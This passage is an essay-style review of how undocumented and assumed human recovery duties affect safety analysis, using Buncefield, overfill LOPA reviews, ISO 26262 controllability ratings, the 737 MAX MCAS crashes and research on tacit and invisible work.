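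His warning shows why noticing a problem is not enough for a protection layer. The control room supervisor confused which pipeline was filling which tank and diverted the wrong one. The red emergency stop button on his screen would not have helped, because nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. To stop the right pipeline in an emergency, they had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on the neighbouring site. The response may even have caused the explosion, as regulators think a spark from the fire pump starting up probably lit the vapour. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), guidance that industry and regulators wrote after the accident, warns analysts that emergency equipment can ignite vapour.

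Nobody died, probably because it happened early on a Sunday. *Gasoline Storage Tank Overfilled* (Marsh, 2026) reports 43 injuries and a cost of £894 million.

Buncefield is poor evidence for keeping people in charge of filling tanks. In August 2003 a gauge on another tank had stuck in the same way, and the fuel rose about four metres without anyone noticing until the independent switch closed the valve. Later versions of the gauging software could raise an alarm when the level stood still during a fill, so software could have detected what the supervisors missed. No tank gauge, however, measures the smell of petrol at the loading bays.

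### Fifteen analyses after the explosion

In response to Buncefield, British fuel companies sent layer of protection analyses of their tanks to HSE. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined 15 of them for the Health and Safety Laboratory, seven in detail. Eleven of the 15 sites relied on two alarms that each needed a person to respond, and only four had a trip that closed the valve automatically.

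The analysts usually gave the operator's response an error probability of 0.1, which they took from a table in the standard without evidence from the site. Some also counted the same person twice. At one site, one worker appeared to answer both the ordinary alarm and the independent one, and the reviewers said the analysis should drop one of the two layers. With each layer set at about 0.1, dropping one makes the estimated accident rate roughly ten times higher.

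Other analysts split a mistake into steps and multiplied the probabilities. Company A expected 14 deliveries of ethanol a year. It put the chance that a ship carried more fuel than documented at 0.001, the chance that a third party missed this at 0.001, and the chance that the tank operator then failed to notice at 0.1. The product is 0.0000014 a year, or about once in 700,000 years. The reviewers doubted the steps were independent and suspected that the analysts had counted the operator's 0.1 a second time, as a protection layer. If the third party's mistake were moderately dependent on the ship's, THERP's formula would make the result about 140 times higher.

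Estimates for lining up the wrong tank differed just as widely:

- Company B used HEART and got 0.0037 per fill, close to the 0.005 in Chambers' later example.
- Company E used its own records, which gave 0.76 misaligned valves a year in 960 transfers, or about 0.0008 each.
- Company A multiplied 0.001 by 0.01 for a second person's check, and got 0.00001.

The sites differ, and records include only the mistakes somebody noticed, but a 370-fold range for much the same error is hard to explain by differences between the sites alone. Across the full sample, the combined frequency of initiating events ranged from about once in 4,000 years to nearly 12 times a year.

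Such differences can change the equipment a company has to buy. Company B's consultant calculated that the site needed a further system with a probability of failure of 0.00264, which is SIL 2. When Chambers and colleagues used values they thought more realistic, the figure fell to 0.000125, which is SIL 3. They also suspected that the company had been too pessimistic about its staff, and recommended at least SIL 2.

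The review is limited because the reviewers took the companies' documents at face value and did not visit the sites. It is also old, but in 2016 Chambers told an audience that the industry's use of human reliability data was still a problem, though it was slowly improving. The practical advice in the 15 analyses was better than the arithmetic, as 11 of them recommended an automatic system with a safety integrity level.

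An unsupported 0.1 is a weak guide to what a company would lose by automating such a site. A device that fails one time in ten is an improvement if staff actually miss three alarms in ten, but it makes protection worse if they miss only one in a hundred, although the calculation would show no change.

The calculation may also leave out what people do away from the alarm panel. At Company B, an operator walked round the site every two hours and would probably see or smell a leak. The company's analysis included his patrol, with a 90/120 (0.75) chance that he would not find the leak within half an hour. Company C's staff also patrolled their tanks, but its analyst left the patrols out of the calculation. If both companies stopped the patrols, only Company B's estimated risk would rise.

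## Pilots and drivers assumed to recover from faults

Risk calculations for a fuel depot explicitly include the worker who answers an alarm. Analysts of cars and aircraft often count on a person earlier, when they decide how serious a fault is. If they expect a competent driver or pilot to handle the fault, which is called an assumed recovery, they rate it as less serious, and the equipment involved then has to meet weaker requirements.

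An assumed recovery is a credited duty, but nobody has to write it down as a procedure or tell the person about it. The signallers on the Cambrian line had an instruction to follow, but a driver who presses harder when the brakes lose their power assistance has probably never heard that safety depends on this response.

### How a driver's skill lowers a grade

Carmakers grade faults in electrical and electronic systems under ISO 26262, an international standard that first appeared in 2011. Engineers take a malfunction, place it in a particular driving situation, and rate three things. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, describes the scales:

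- Exposure is how often cars are in that situation, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently).
- Severity is the harm that could follow, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- Controllability is how well an average driver, trained and in a fit state, could avoid the harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

Engineers then add the three numbers. A total of 10 gives integrity level D, the strictest; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the total is below 7 or any rating is zero, the fault gets no integrity level and the carmaker's ordinary quality management is enough.

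In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 such assessments from real car projects, all about a vehicle whose motor drives it when it should not. In one, the car is slowing down at 40 km/h at a city junction while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. Without slowing further, the car would get there in about three seconds. The experts gave the scene the highest ratings for exposure and severity, but rated controllability C1 because the driver had a realistic chance to avoid the collision. The ratings add up to 8, which is level B.

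With exposure and severity at their highest, controllability alone decides the level:

| Controllability | Total | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| C0, controllable in general | Not counted, because one rating is zero | None |
| C1, easily controllable | 8 | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 9 | C |
| C3, difficult or impossible to control | 10 | D |

Wu and colleagues tested a language model that rated the same scene C3, which led to a D. They think it based its rating mainly on how bad the collision would be and didn't account for the driver's chance to prevent it. The model's answer would be about right for a car without a driver.

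Schildbach expects the controllability rating to rise to C3 in most highly automated cars, because the person inside may be blind, disabled or untrained. The motor and its electronics stay the same, but the permitted rate of random hardware failures falls from 100 per billion hours at level B to 10 at level D. Each component takes the strictest level of any safety goal it serves, so the stricter level also spreads to other components.

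The largest jump starts from the top row of the table. A fault that practically any driver could handle needed no integrity level, so engineers may have spent little effort on it, but without a driver it could require level D.

Removing the driver does not always lead to a C3 rating, however. Wu and colleagues note that the standard also considers the reactions of other people at risk, so a pedestrian's ability to step back still counts. An automated system might also brake as well as the driver would have. Recovery then depends on that system, and somebody has to show that it works in the situations where the carmaker counted on a driver.

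### Assumptions that come with the car

Engineers who design a driverless car from scratch can redo the ratings, but a company that converts an existing car may not have the carmaker's analysis. Koopman and colleagues call the mistake that can follow the implicit controllability pitfall. The company argues that the car conforms to the safety standard but overlooks that the carmaker assessed it assuming a driver at the wheel. The automation must now perform every recovery that the carmaker expected of the driver, and the safety case is incomplete if it cannot.

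Pressing harder on the brake pedal is one of several examples. Drivers also keep control of a car after a tyre bursts, and steer to safety when debris has smashed the windscreen. They pump the brakes by hand when the anti-lock system fails on a slippery road. If the headlights fail at speed, they stop the car using whatever light there is, and if the car accelerates by itself, they try to bring it under control.

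Koopman and colleagues do not say how often drivers make each of these interventions or which ones any carmaker has credited. Automation could probably do some of them better than a person. For example, a vehicle that senses its surroundings by radar has less need for headlights. The brake pedal is harder to automate, because a motor sized for ordinary braking may not have the extra force, and nobody would think to specify it without knowing about the assumption.

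Koopman and colleagues advise companies to obtain the carmaker's assumptions or reconstruct them, and then either show that the automation can meet each one or argue for safety in another way. A company that cannot get the assumptions should analyse how each part of the vehicle might fail and what the automation would do in response. The researchers expect it to be hard to determine this way whether the car can handle its worst malfunctions unaided. They also want the company to assume that it will encounter the defects reported on similar production cars, including late braking and a drivetrain that reports the wrong direction of travel.

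Defect reports probably miss some relevant faults, because a driver who corrects a small fault without thinking has little reason to report it. A component's good service record can also hide faults, since drivers' caution helped to produce it.

Language models are not yet an easy way to reconstruct the ratings. Wu and colleagues tested nine, and the best, GPT-5.5, scored 0.216 for controllability on a measure with a maximum of 1. A crude rule based on distance and whether anyone was driving did better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Newer models may have improved, but the test was easier than the real task in that it gave the models a full description of each scene and its malfunction.

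ISO 26262 also contains a more general assumption about drivers. Schildbach points out that it tacitly treats a vehicle as safe once a faulty function has detected its fault and switched itself off. This is reasonable for a driving aid, because the driver is still steering. Switching off a driverless car's steering on a motorway creates another hazard, so the car has to keep working after a fault.

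### Replacing the controllability rating

Koopman and Widen call controllability "potentially problematic" for vehicles without a crew, and several engineers have tried to replace or extend it. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, Monkhouse's doctoral thesis (2022), covers cars in which a person and a machine share the driving. It sets out a model of who is responsible for each driving skill, a method for finding hazards in how those responsibilities are divided, and a pattern for the safety case. Monkhouse tried the method on several systems, one of them with engineers from the self-driving company Oxbotica, and regards it as a proof of concept that practitioners still have to test in product development.

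*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) divides controllability into transferability and predictability for vehicles with nobody at the controls. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to switch from its main driving system to a fallback that brings it to a safe state before a fault causes harm, without creating a new danger. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's actions in time to respond. Three of the paper's six authors work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

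Transferability has four classes, from T0 for a seamless handover to T3 for no workable fallback. A company must support its class with tests under stated conditions, and may claim only the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate. If a truck reached safety in 95 of 100 tests, the company could claim a success rate of about 89%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

Shinde and colleagues also compare the class that the design promises with the class that the vehicle can achieve in a particular place:

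Δ*T* = *T*(achievable) − *T*(designed)

Suppose a truck's designers claim T1 because it can pull onto the hard shoulder after a fault. Where roadworks block the shoulder, the truck can only stop in its lane, which might be T2. The gap is then 1, and the company has to qualify its claim, gather more evidence or keep the truck off such roads. Engineers could seldom make this comparison for a human driver, whose ability was mostly assumed in the old rating.

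The proposal has two gaps. It defers setting the success rate for each class, and it starts from a list of faults that a company cannot identify without the carmaker's analysis.

Shinde and colleagues offer the classes as a supplement to ISO 26262, which has not yet changed. In its presentation *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), the British vehicle-engineering firm HORIBA MIRA expected the standard's third edition in late 2027. The volume that defines the standard's terms, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), was still a working draft in March 2026. Makers of automated cars have separate guidance in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025).

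### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Aircraft manufacturers class each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic according to its effects, taking the pilot's expected response into account. They do not rate controllability separately, so someone who sees only the rating "major" cannot tell how much it depends on the pilot.

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air). To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from either of two angle-of-attack sensors could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed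 high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the American accident investigation board, describes how Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS activating when it should not. Boeing classed this as "major", which meant that it should rarely happen and might reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or add to their workload. The assessment relied on four assumptions:

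- Pilots readily recognise the movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- They do not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- They follow the emergency procedures that they have learned by heart.

Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, consistent with the rules and guidance of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The "major" classification then determined how strict the requirements were for every system that supported MCAS.

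Boeing checked the pilots' response in a simulator, where its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see the response regardless of what had caused the movement, so its engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor or the other warnings it would set off. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, had pilots assess it in the simulator again, and kept the classification.

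### Three flights with a faulty sensor

In October 2018 the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning that continued throughout the flight. The airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down, and they countered it several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight.

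On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October, a different crew met the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push with the switches on the control wheel, but they only partly countered the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

Nine days later the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that put the assumed recovery in writing. The new text described what pilots might notice when a sensor failed in this way, and instructed them to disconnect the stabiliser motor and leave it disconnected for the rest of the flight.

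On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX read 59 degrees higher than the right one shortly after take-off. The captain partly countered MCAS's first nose-down push and fully countered the second. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and, as far as the flight recorder shows, used them. The aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About half a minute before the crash, the recorder picked up two short electric trim commands, which suggests that somebody had reconnected the motor. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll of the two crashes to 346.

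The NTSB found that the crews on the three flights responded differently from one another, and that none of them, including the crew who landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect the pilots' response. The faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off most of the other warnings, which made it harder for the pilots to recover. The Cambrian signallers had a similar problem when a software thread stopped, because this lost the speed restrictions and also kept their flags green.

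### What certification rules have changed

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing, and then the makers of all other airliners certified in the United States, to review every assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to consider all the warnings that could accompany the fault. It asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators, develop ways of testing such assumptions and write those methods into its rules. It also wanted cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first, and asked the FAA to develop and then enforce design standards for them.

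The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 required an expert review of the assumptions that manufacturers and the FAA make about pilots, including how quickly pilots respond when warnings conflict. The Act also requires the FAA to include airline pilots of varied experience, from American and foreign carriers, when it evaluates what training pilots need for a new airliner, according to Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*.

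Progress on testing the assumptions themselves has been slower. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), a review by an association of aircraft manufacturers, found no guidance on how to validate the assumptions about the crew in a hazard assessment. It recommended that industry create a method for documenting, tracing and testing them. The European regulator had published a memo on the subject in 2022 and proposed changes to its cockpit requirements.

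*System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA's main revision of its assessment rules since the crashes, took effect in September 2024 and deals largely with equipment failures that stay hidden until a second failure occurs. It lists four NTSB recommendations that it addresses, none from the 2019 report. But guidance issued with the rule responds to a 2014 recommendation that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions behind new technology, which could include assumptions about pilots.

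Manufacturers have since begun to fill the gap themselves. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* lists a method for predicting crew errors, from December 2024, and one for choosing representative test pilots, from December 2025. These methods should make it harder to repeat Boeing's simulator test in the same form, but they do not bind manufacturers as a regulation would.

### Better assumptions or less reliance

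Boeing's mistake may have been its assumptions about how pilots would respond, rather than its reliance on them. The first Lion Air crew to face the fault landed safely, and the NTSB called for tested assumptions and clearer warnings but did not ask manufacturers to stop relying on pilots. Boeing could have run a better test with the equipment it had by simulating the faulty sensor and all the warnings it triggered.

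But engineers can't make sound assumptions without a way to find out what pilots will do. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry, cited by the NTSB, found no method for estimating how likely human error is with a particular design, and found the existing qualitative methods unsatisfactory. In 2019 the NTSB believed that better methods probably existed, though certification did not require them. In *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the FAA, Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) still list the assessment of manufacturers' assumptions about response times and error rates as a research gap. They add that engineers can learn little about one situation from a response time measured in another.

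Three flights are too few to give a success rate, but they show that trained crews can respond very differently to much the same fault. If a realistic simulator test had shown the same variety, Boeing would have had good reason to choose a more serious class than "major", and the stricter requirements would probably have made the design less dependent on the crew. NTSB notes that experts generally want a design to limit the consequences of any human error. After the first crash, Boeing developed a software update that added layers of protection to MCAS.

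The crashes are also poor evidence that pilots are the weak part of the system. MCAS was automatic, and by adding it Boeing gave pilots a new fault to recover from. Without a pilot, the first Lion Air flight would have needed another way to recognise the false reading and stop the stabiliser.

Carmakers may likewise have overestimated drivers' ability to recover from faults. If so, removing the driver takes away less protection than the controllability ratings imply, but the car's parts are already weaker than they should be, and a driverless version would have the same weak parts.

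## Duties that appear in no document

When a carmaker assumes that drivers will press harder on a failing brake, the assumption affects a controllability rating, and an engineer might recover it by working backwards from the rating. An engineer cannot do this for uncredited duties, such as the Buncefield supervisors' use of an alarm clock or the patrols at Company C, because no safety document mentions them.

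Such duties are easy to confuse with skill. A train driver who stops exactly at the platform mark in the rain is doing a specified task well. Designers of an automatic train are unlikely to forget accurate stopping, because they will specify it and test for it. One way to find the unwritten duties is to ask what would be missing if a machine that passed every test in its specification replaced the person. In the driver's case, one example is feeling a dip in the track.

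Shortcuts are harder to separate from hidden duties, because the documents leave out both. *The archetypes of human work* (Shorrock, 2017) describes a "messy reality" of adjustments, compromises and workarounds that are hard to prescribe or identify and that insiders come to find unremarkable. Some of these habits protect people, while others only get the shift finished sooner. They have to be told apart by their effect on risk rather than by whether they follow the rules, since a few departures from the rules make a system safer. For example, a signaller who skips a comparison to save two minutes is following a bad habit, not performing a hidden duty.

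Famous rescues are also a poor guide to these duties. When a pilot lands a crippled aircraft, an inquiry will probably follow, and many documents will then describe the rescue. Rankin, Lundberg and Woltjer's *A Framework for Learning from Adaptive Performance* describes more ordinary work, in which nurses, air traffic controllers and control-room operators adapt continuously because events do not fit the plan. Most uncredited duties are probably on this scale, as when the driver at Lamington mentioned a bit of a dip without setting out to rescue anybody.

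### Finishing the design

One explanation for these duties is that designers leave the system's design incomplete. *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems* (Rasmussen and Goodstein, 1987) treats the designer, the automatic system and the operators as a team. The designer cannot foresee the right response to every disturbance, so needs a representative on site who can take over. The operator's work then is in many respects "a completion of the system design". If a company removes the operators, those parts of the design stay unfinished unless someone has learned how the operators were completing them.

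Designers often do not learn this. Rasmussen and Goodstein observe that engineers working with proven technology mostly update earlier designs and do little thorough analysis of the operators' task. Operators also seldom learn the designers' reasons. Manuals explain how a pump behaves but rarely why the designer chose that arrangement, and when plant staff ask the supplier, the person who knew may have moved to another job.

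Rasmussen and Goodstein were mainly concerned with disturbances, but the sociologist Brian Wynne argued in *Unruly Technology* (1988) that people run complicated technology by informal rules even on ordinary days, and that official rules tend to follow practice instead of governing it. Outsiders usually notice this only after an accident, when an inquiry compares the practice with the rule book. If Wynne is right, an informal practice that turns up in an accident report may have been just as common on days when nothing went wrong.

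Safety specialists now mostly discuss this as the difference between work as imagined and work as done. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Hollnagel (2017) defines the first as the explicit or implicit assumptions people have about how work should be done, and the second as how people actually do it. He traces the distinction to French ergonomists writing in 1955. People who plan their own day soon notice where it departs from the plan and adjust. The difference persists when somebody plans other people's work from a distance, with outdated information and little chance of feedback. An engineer who specifies a machine to replace an operator is in that position, and the machine will do the job as the engineer imagined it.

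Hollnagel believes that nobody can prescribe work precisely, even in principle, because every prescription assumes certain working conditions. He allows that chip and drug factories can come close, at considerable cost, by controlling those conditions tightly. So the number of hidden duties in a job probably depends a good deal on how tightly its working conditions are controlled.

The difference between imagined and actual work also includes wasted effort and mistakes. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, in *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, like the two terms because people can use them to compare the versions without insisting that either is right. That is a sensible way to begin studying a job, but a designer who is about to automate it has to decide whether to keep each practice.

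### What people intend and what they specify

Engineers have met the same problem when specifying machines that replace people. McDermid and colleagues note that people cope well with goals that nobody has fully defined, such as driving from York to London, and "fill in" the details themselves. Passengers don't tell a taxi driver to slow down beside a school at home time, for example. When a machine drives, its developers have to make such decisions in advance or leave them to whatever the machine has learned.

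Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, call the difference between intended and specified functionality the semantic gap. It exists when people's implicit and ambiguous intentions are more diverse than the explicit specification. They give three causes: unpredictable surroundings, the complexity of the system and its interactions, and the transfer of decisions from a person to a machine that lacks the person's understanding of the context. The first two can leave gaps even when an operator is in charge, but the operator is then there to deal with them.

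The semantic gap and hidden duties partly overlap, since both concern things missing from a system's specification. The semantic gap is whatever people intend the system to do that the specification omits, and hidden duties are the omitted things operators do that lower risk. A specification might omit how a laser sensor should cope with heavy spray, which is a semantic gap but not a hidden duty, because no human driver ever had that task. A driver who detours round a burning building helps the fire engines without intending to, so engineers who asked everybody what they wanted from a driverless car could still miss her detour.

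Developers can search for what they have left out. Under ISO 21448, a car standard on hazards that arise without any component failing, they should look for conditions that expose a system's shortcomings and argue that unknown conditions of this kind are acceptably unlikely. Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for how many may remain. A developer could therefore follow it and still not know whether they had searched long enough.

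### Why the documents miss them

A procedure normally starts from a cue that somebody wrote down, such as a water level or a flashing light. Uncredited duties tend to start from cues that nobody listed, like a strange smell or a gauge that has been still for too long. An analyst who works through the listed cues will miss the responses to unlisted ones.

These duties also leave little evidence when they are done successfully. If a supervisor's alarm clock reminds him to switch tanks, the night's records show a normal transfer. Outsiders probably know about the clock at Buncefield only because the depot exploded. Hollnagel notes that organisations often have to explain how people were working when something goes wrong, but hardly ever do so when it goes right.

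Interviews help less than one might hope. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who gave the classic account of tacit knowledge, begins *Tacit Knowing* (1962) by observing that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist can keep his balance for years with no idea how he does it, or with an entirely wrong one. Polanyi's *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) states the rule. To correct a lean at angle *α* while riding at speed *v*, the cyclist steers towards the side of the lean, on a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*α*, so the curve is gentler at higher speeds. Few cyclists could state this rule, and memorising it would not keep a beginner upright.

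Polanyi also cites an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not correctly identify the syllables when asked. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding in 1956 but accepted it in 1960 after surveying the field. These were small laboratory tasks, very different from control room work, but an operator might similarly become uneasy at a noise that tends to precede trouble, and then name the wrong noise in an interview.

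The setting of an interview can also make it hard for operators to describe what they notice. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs pictures of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and according to Polanyi he recognised the man only when he saw a film of the man walking. A train driver sitting in an office with a track diagram may likewise be unable to say what he would notice at 110 mph.

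Engineers can still learn about tacit skills. Polanyi accepts that studies of movement can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, though he thinks such studies are always incomplete. Somebody worked out the cyclist's rule without relying on cyclists to explain what they do. Designers may have to watch the work as well as ask about it, and researchers are still developing methods for this, such as the one Ashraf, Jei and colleagues (2026) propose in *Performance Analysis Technique*.

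People also keep quiet for more mundane reasons. Shorrock (2020), in *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*, adds a third version of work, the one people describe to others. It differs from what they actually do, partly because technical details are hard to explain and partly because people fear what will happen if they disclose them. A supervisor who frees a stuck gauge with an unofficial trick may not want to tell the manager who is about to reorganise his job.

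Even a duty that colleagues know well may have no one to defend it when a company plans a change. Nardi (1998), in *A Web on the Wind*, observes that reorganisations often eliminate invisible work because nobody recognises that people are doing it, so the new plans give it no time or staff. Her example is Apple's company library, which managers closed during budget cuts. During a visit meant to persuade him of the library's value, one executive remarked that the engineers should already know all this.

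*Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Star and Strauss, 1999) argues that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People see work through indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and the indicators change with the setting. This helps explain how a duty can be obvious to one manager and invisible to another. In Britain, a train company employs the driver, while Network Rail owns the track. If the train company judges its drivers by punctuality, a driver's report of rough track appears in its figures only as a delay, and the repair appears in Network Rail's budget.

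Other duties belong to no single job. *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work* uses the term "articulation work" for what people do in real time to get things back on track after something unexpected. Its examples include head nurses and air traffic controllers. An event that is routine for one person may be an emergency for another, and somebody has to reconcile the two. A task analysis that takes each job separately could easily miss the person who does this.

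A safety case could record more of this work than it usually does. Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024) report in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* that most guidance on safety cases concerns design and the period before operation, so a design's safety case may cover the operators with a loose reference to "standard operating procedures". They propose marking each point where the argument depends on operation and supplying separate evidence for it. On an airliner, opening a door in an emergency releases an evacuation chute, so somebody has to switch the doors to manual after every normal flight. Under their approach, the safety case would include the airline's evidence that this happens.

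This would make credited duties much easier to find, but nobody can mark an uncredited duty this way, because the argument does not depend on it. One of Fenn and colleagues' examples, a safety case for an insulin pump, comes close to covering such duties. It requires evidence that somebody will identify any new hazards that arise in use, so noticing trouble becomes a credited duty and nobody has to list the kinds of trouble in advance.

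### Hard cases

Some habits lower one risk and raise another. Suppose a control-room operator overrides an interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous action, to keep a cooling pump running during a disturbance. The plant is less likely to overheat, but it has lost the interlock's protection against some other hazard. Rasmussen and Goodstein warn that an operator may particularly need the designer's reasons when deciding whether to override such protection, and those reasons seldom reach him. It makes sense to judge the habit separately for each hazard, because the operator performs a hidden duty by reducing the risk of overheating but also creates the other risk. An overall verdict would hide from the designer that whatever replaces the operator should keep the plant cool without overriding the interlock.

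A check that duplicates another safeguard helps only when that safeguard misses a hazard. If a hazard arises *h* times a year, the other safeguards miss it with probability *m*, and a person then catches it with probability *c*, the person prevents *h* × *m* × *c* accidents a year. For example, a fuel site might have one serious leak every ten years and gas detectors that miss one leak in ten (both figures are invented). Company B's analyst gave the operator's patrol a 0.25 chance of finding a leak in time. The patrol would then prevent 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0025 accidents a year, or one in 400 years.

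The value of *c* has to be the one that applies when the other safeguards have failed. If the operator finds only leaks that the detectors have already reported, *c* is zero and the patrol adds no protection against leaks, however many he finds. *c* can also differ between faults, as it probably did for the Cambrian signallers' check.

Some duties exist only because the equipment is bad. The Buncefield supervisors, for example, would not have needed their trick for freeing the stuck tank gauge if the gauge had been sound. The trick was still a hidden duty, because a company that automated the filling and kept the gauge would lose that protection. However, the right response is to replace the gauge rather than teach a machine the trick. The supervisors' workaround may also have hidden how bad the gauge was.

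Here "duty" covers anything workers do that safety depends on, whether or not anyone could demand it. This is broader than the ordinary sense, in which people can blame someone for neglecting a duty. Nobody could blame the driver for staying in the traffic jam and blocking the fire engine by accident. The difference matters to workers because once an employer writes a helpful habit into a job description, they become answerable for it, perhaps without extra time or pay. Nardi notes that both revealing and concealing expertise can have drawbacks. Workers who expect drawbacks from revealing theirs have one more reason not to volunteer what they do.

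### How a supposed duty could turn out to do nothing

A claim that operators perform an undocumented safety duty is much easier to test if it is specific and made beforehand. Such a claim states that a certain cue occurs, that operators act on it more often than they would without it, and that their action prevents harm which the other safeguards would have let through. Any of these can be false. If the people defending a duty cannot name a cue or a hazard, there is not yet anything to test. Duties that people discover only in hindsight are hard to test because, after an accident at an automated plant, somebody can always think of something a person would have done, and if no accident happens, they can say that the plant has been lucky.

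A railway could test the claim that train drivers detect bad track by comparing their reports with measurements of the track. If drivers reported a rough ride no more often over defects than over sound track, they would not be detecting defects. If their reports were accurate but maintenance staff already knew about every defect in time, *m* would be zero and the reports would prevent nothing. The evidence from Lamington is mixed, because only one driver reported the dip without being asked.

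For rarer cues, a company could run exercises in which a gauge sticks during some sessions and works in others. If operators were no more likely to investigate when the gauge had stuck, the company could stop relying on them to notice. Operators who know they are in an exercise will probably be more alert than usual, so a failure to notice would be stronger evidence than a success.

Waiting for accidents is a poor way to test whether a patrol matters. On the figures for the fuel site, a leak would go undetected about once in 133 years with both the detectors and the patrol, and once in 100 years with the detectors alone. No company could see that difference in its own records, so a few years without an accident after automation would be no evidence that the patrol had been useless.

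Nardi describes a case, from customer service rather than safety, in which researchers could measure what happened when a design took account of invisible work. The telephone company US West had a prototype of a partly automated directory-enquiry service, based on the idea of a standard call. Michael Muller and his colleagues found that operators were helping callers work through badly formed requests, and they changed how the prototype divided the call between the machine and the operator. The new version did better on customer acceptance, operator acceptance and time per enquiry. This is weak evidence that the hidden work mattered, because second versions often improve for other reasons. A stronger test would have compared the new version with a redesign by people who had never studied the operators.

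## How often operators prevent harm and how often they cause it

US West's researchers could compare two versions of a service by timing operators, who answered enquiries all day. Prevented accidents are much harder to count, because successful interventions seldom leave a record. Commercial aviation probably has the best data on how often operators prevent and cause accidents, but even it has little on prevention.

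Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, illustrate the problem with a story from the Second World War. Analysts plotted the bullet holes on Allied aircraft that had returned and at first wanted to add armour where the holes clustered. Abraham Wald pointed out that these aircraft had survived being hit there, so the armour should go where they had no holes. Accident files have the opposite bias, because they contain the flights that went wrong and leave out the millions on which someone may have corrected a problem.

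Airline accidents are also too rare to reveal small changes in safety. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, with one fatal accident in ten million flights, a safety measure's effect might take up to six years to appear in the statistics. By then, too much else has changed for anyone to confidently credit the measure.

### What observers saw on ordinary flights

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by watching flights that end normally. In a line operations safety audit, trained observers watch a crew and note the threats it meets, the errors it makes and how it recovers. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) combines such audits with accident reports, incident reports and interviews. The working group included the FAA, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and academics.

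Aircraft malfunctions were a threat on 20% of normal flights. Bad weather was a threat on almost 60%, though this covers everything from poor visibility to thunderstorms. Only 10% of flights followed the plan the crew first entered in the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route.

The 20% figure does not show how many accidents were prevented, because some of the malfunctions might have ended harmlessly even if nobody had responded. The group also found that malfunctions were a threat in over half of the major incidents it reviewed but a factor in only 15% of the accidents. This difference may suggest that crews usually stopped a malfunction in time, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the group describes those incidents as cases in which the pilots had succeeded.

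The group also found that the aviation system is designed to rely on pilots. Regulators may accept less capable equipment for a new operation if they assume that pilots will compensate for it, and compensating is then a credited duty. For example, a pilot may use a navigation map to confirm the aircraft's position at the start of the take-off roll, instead of relying on an automatic update. Pilots also have to check the holding pattern they select, because some of those stored in flight management systems are wrong.

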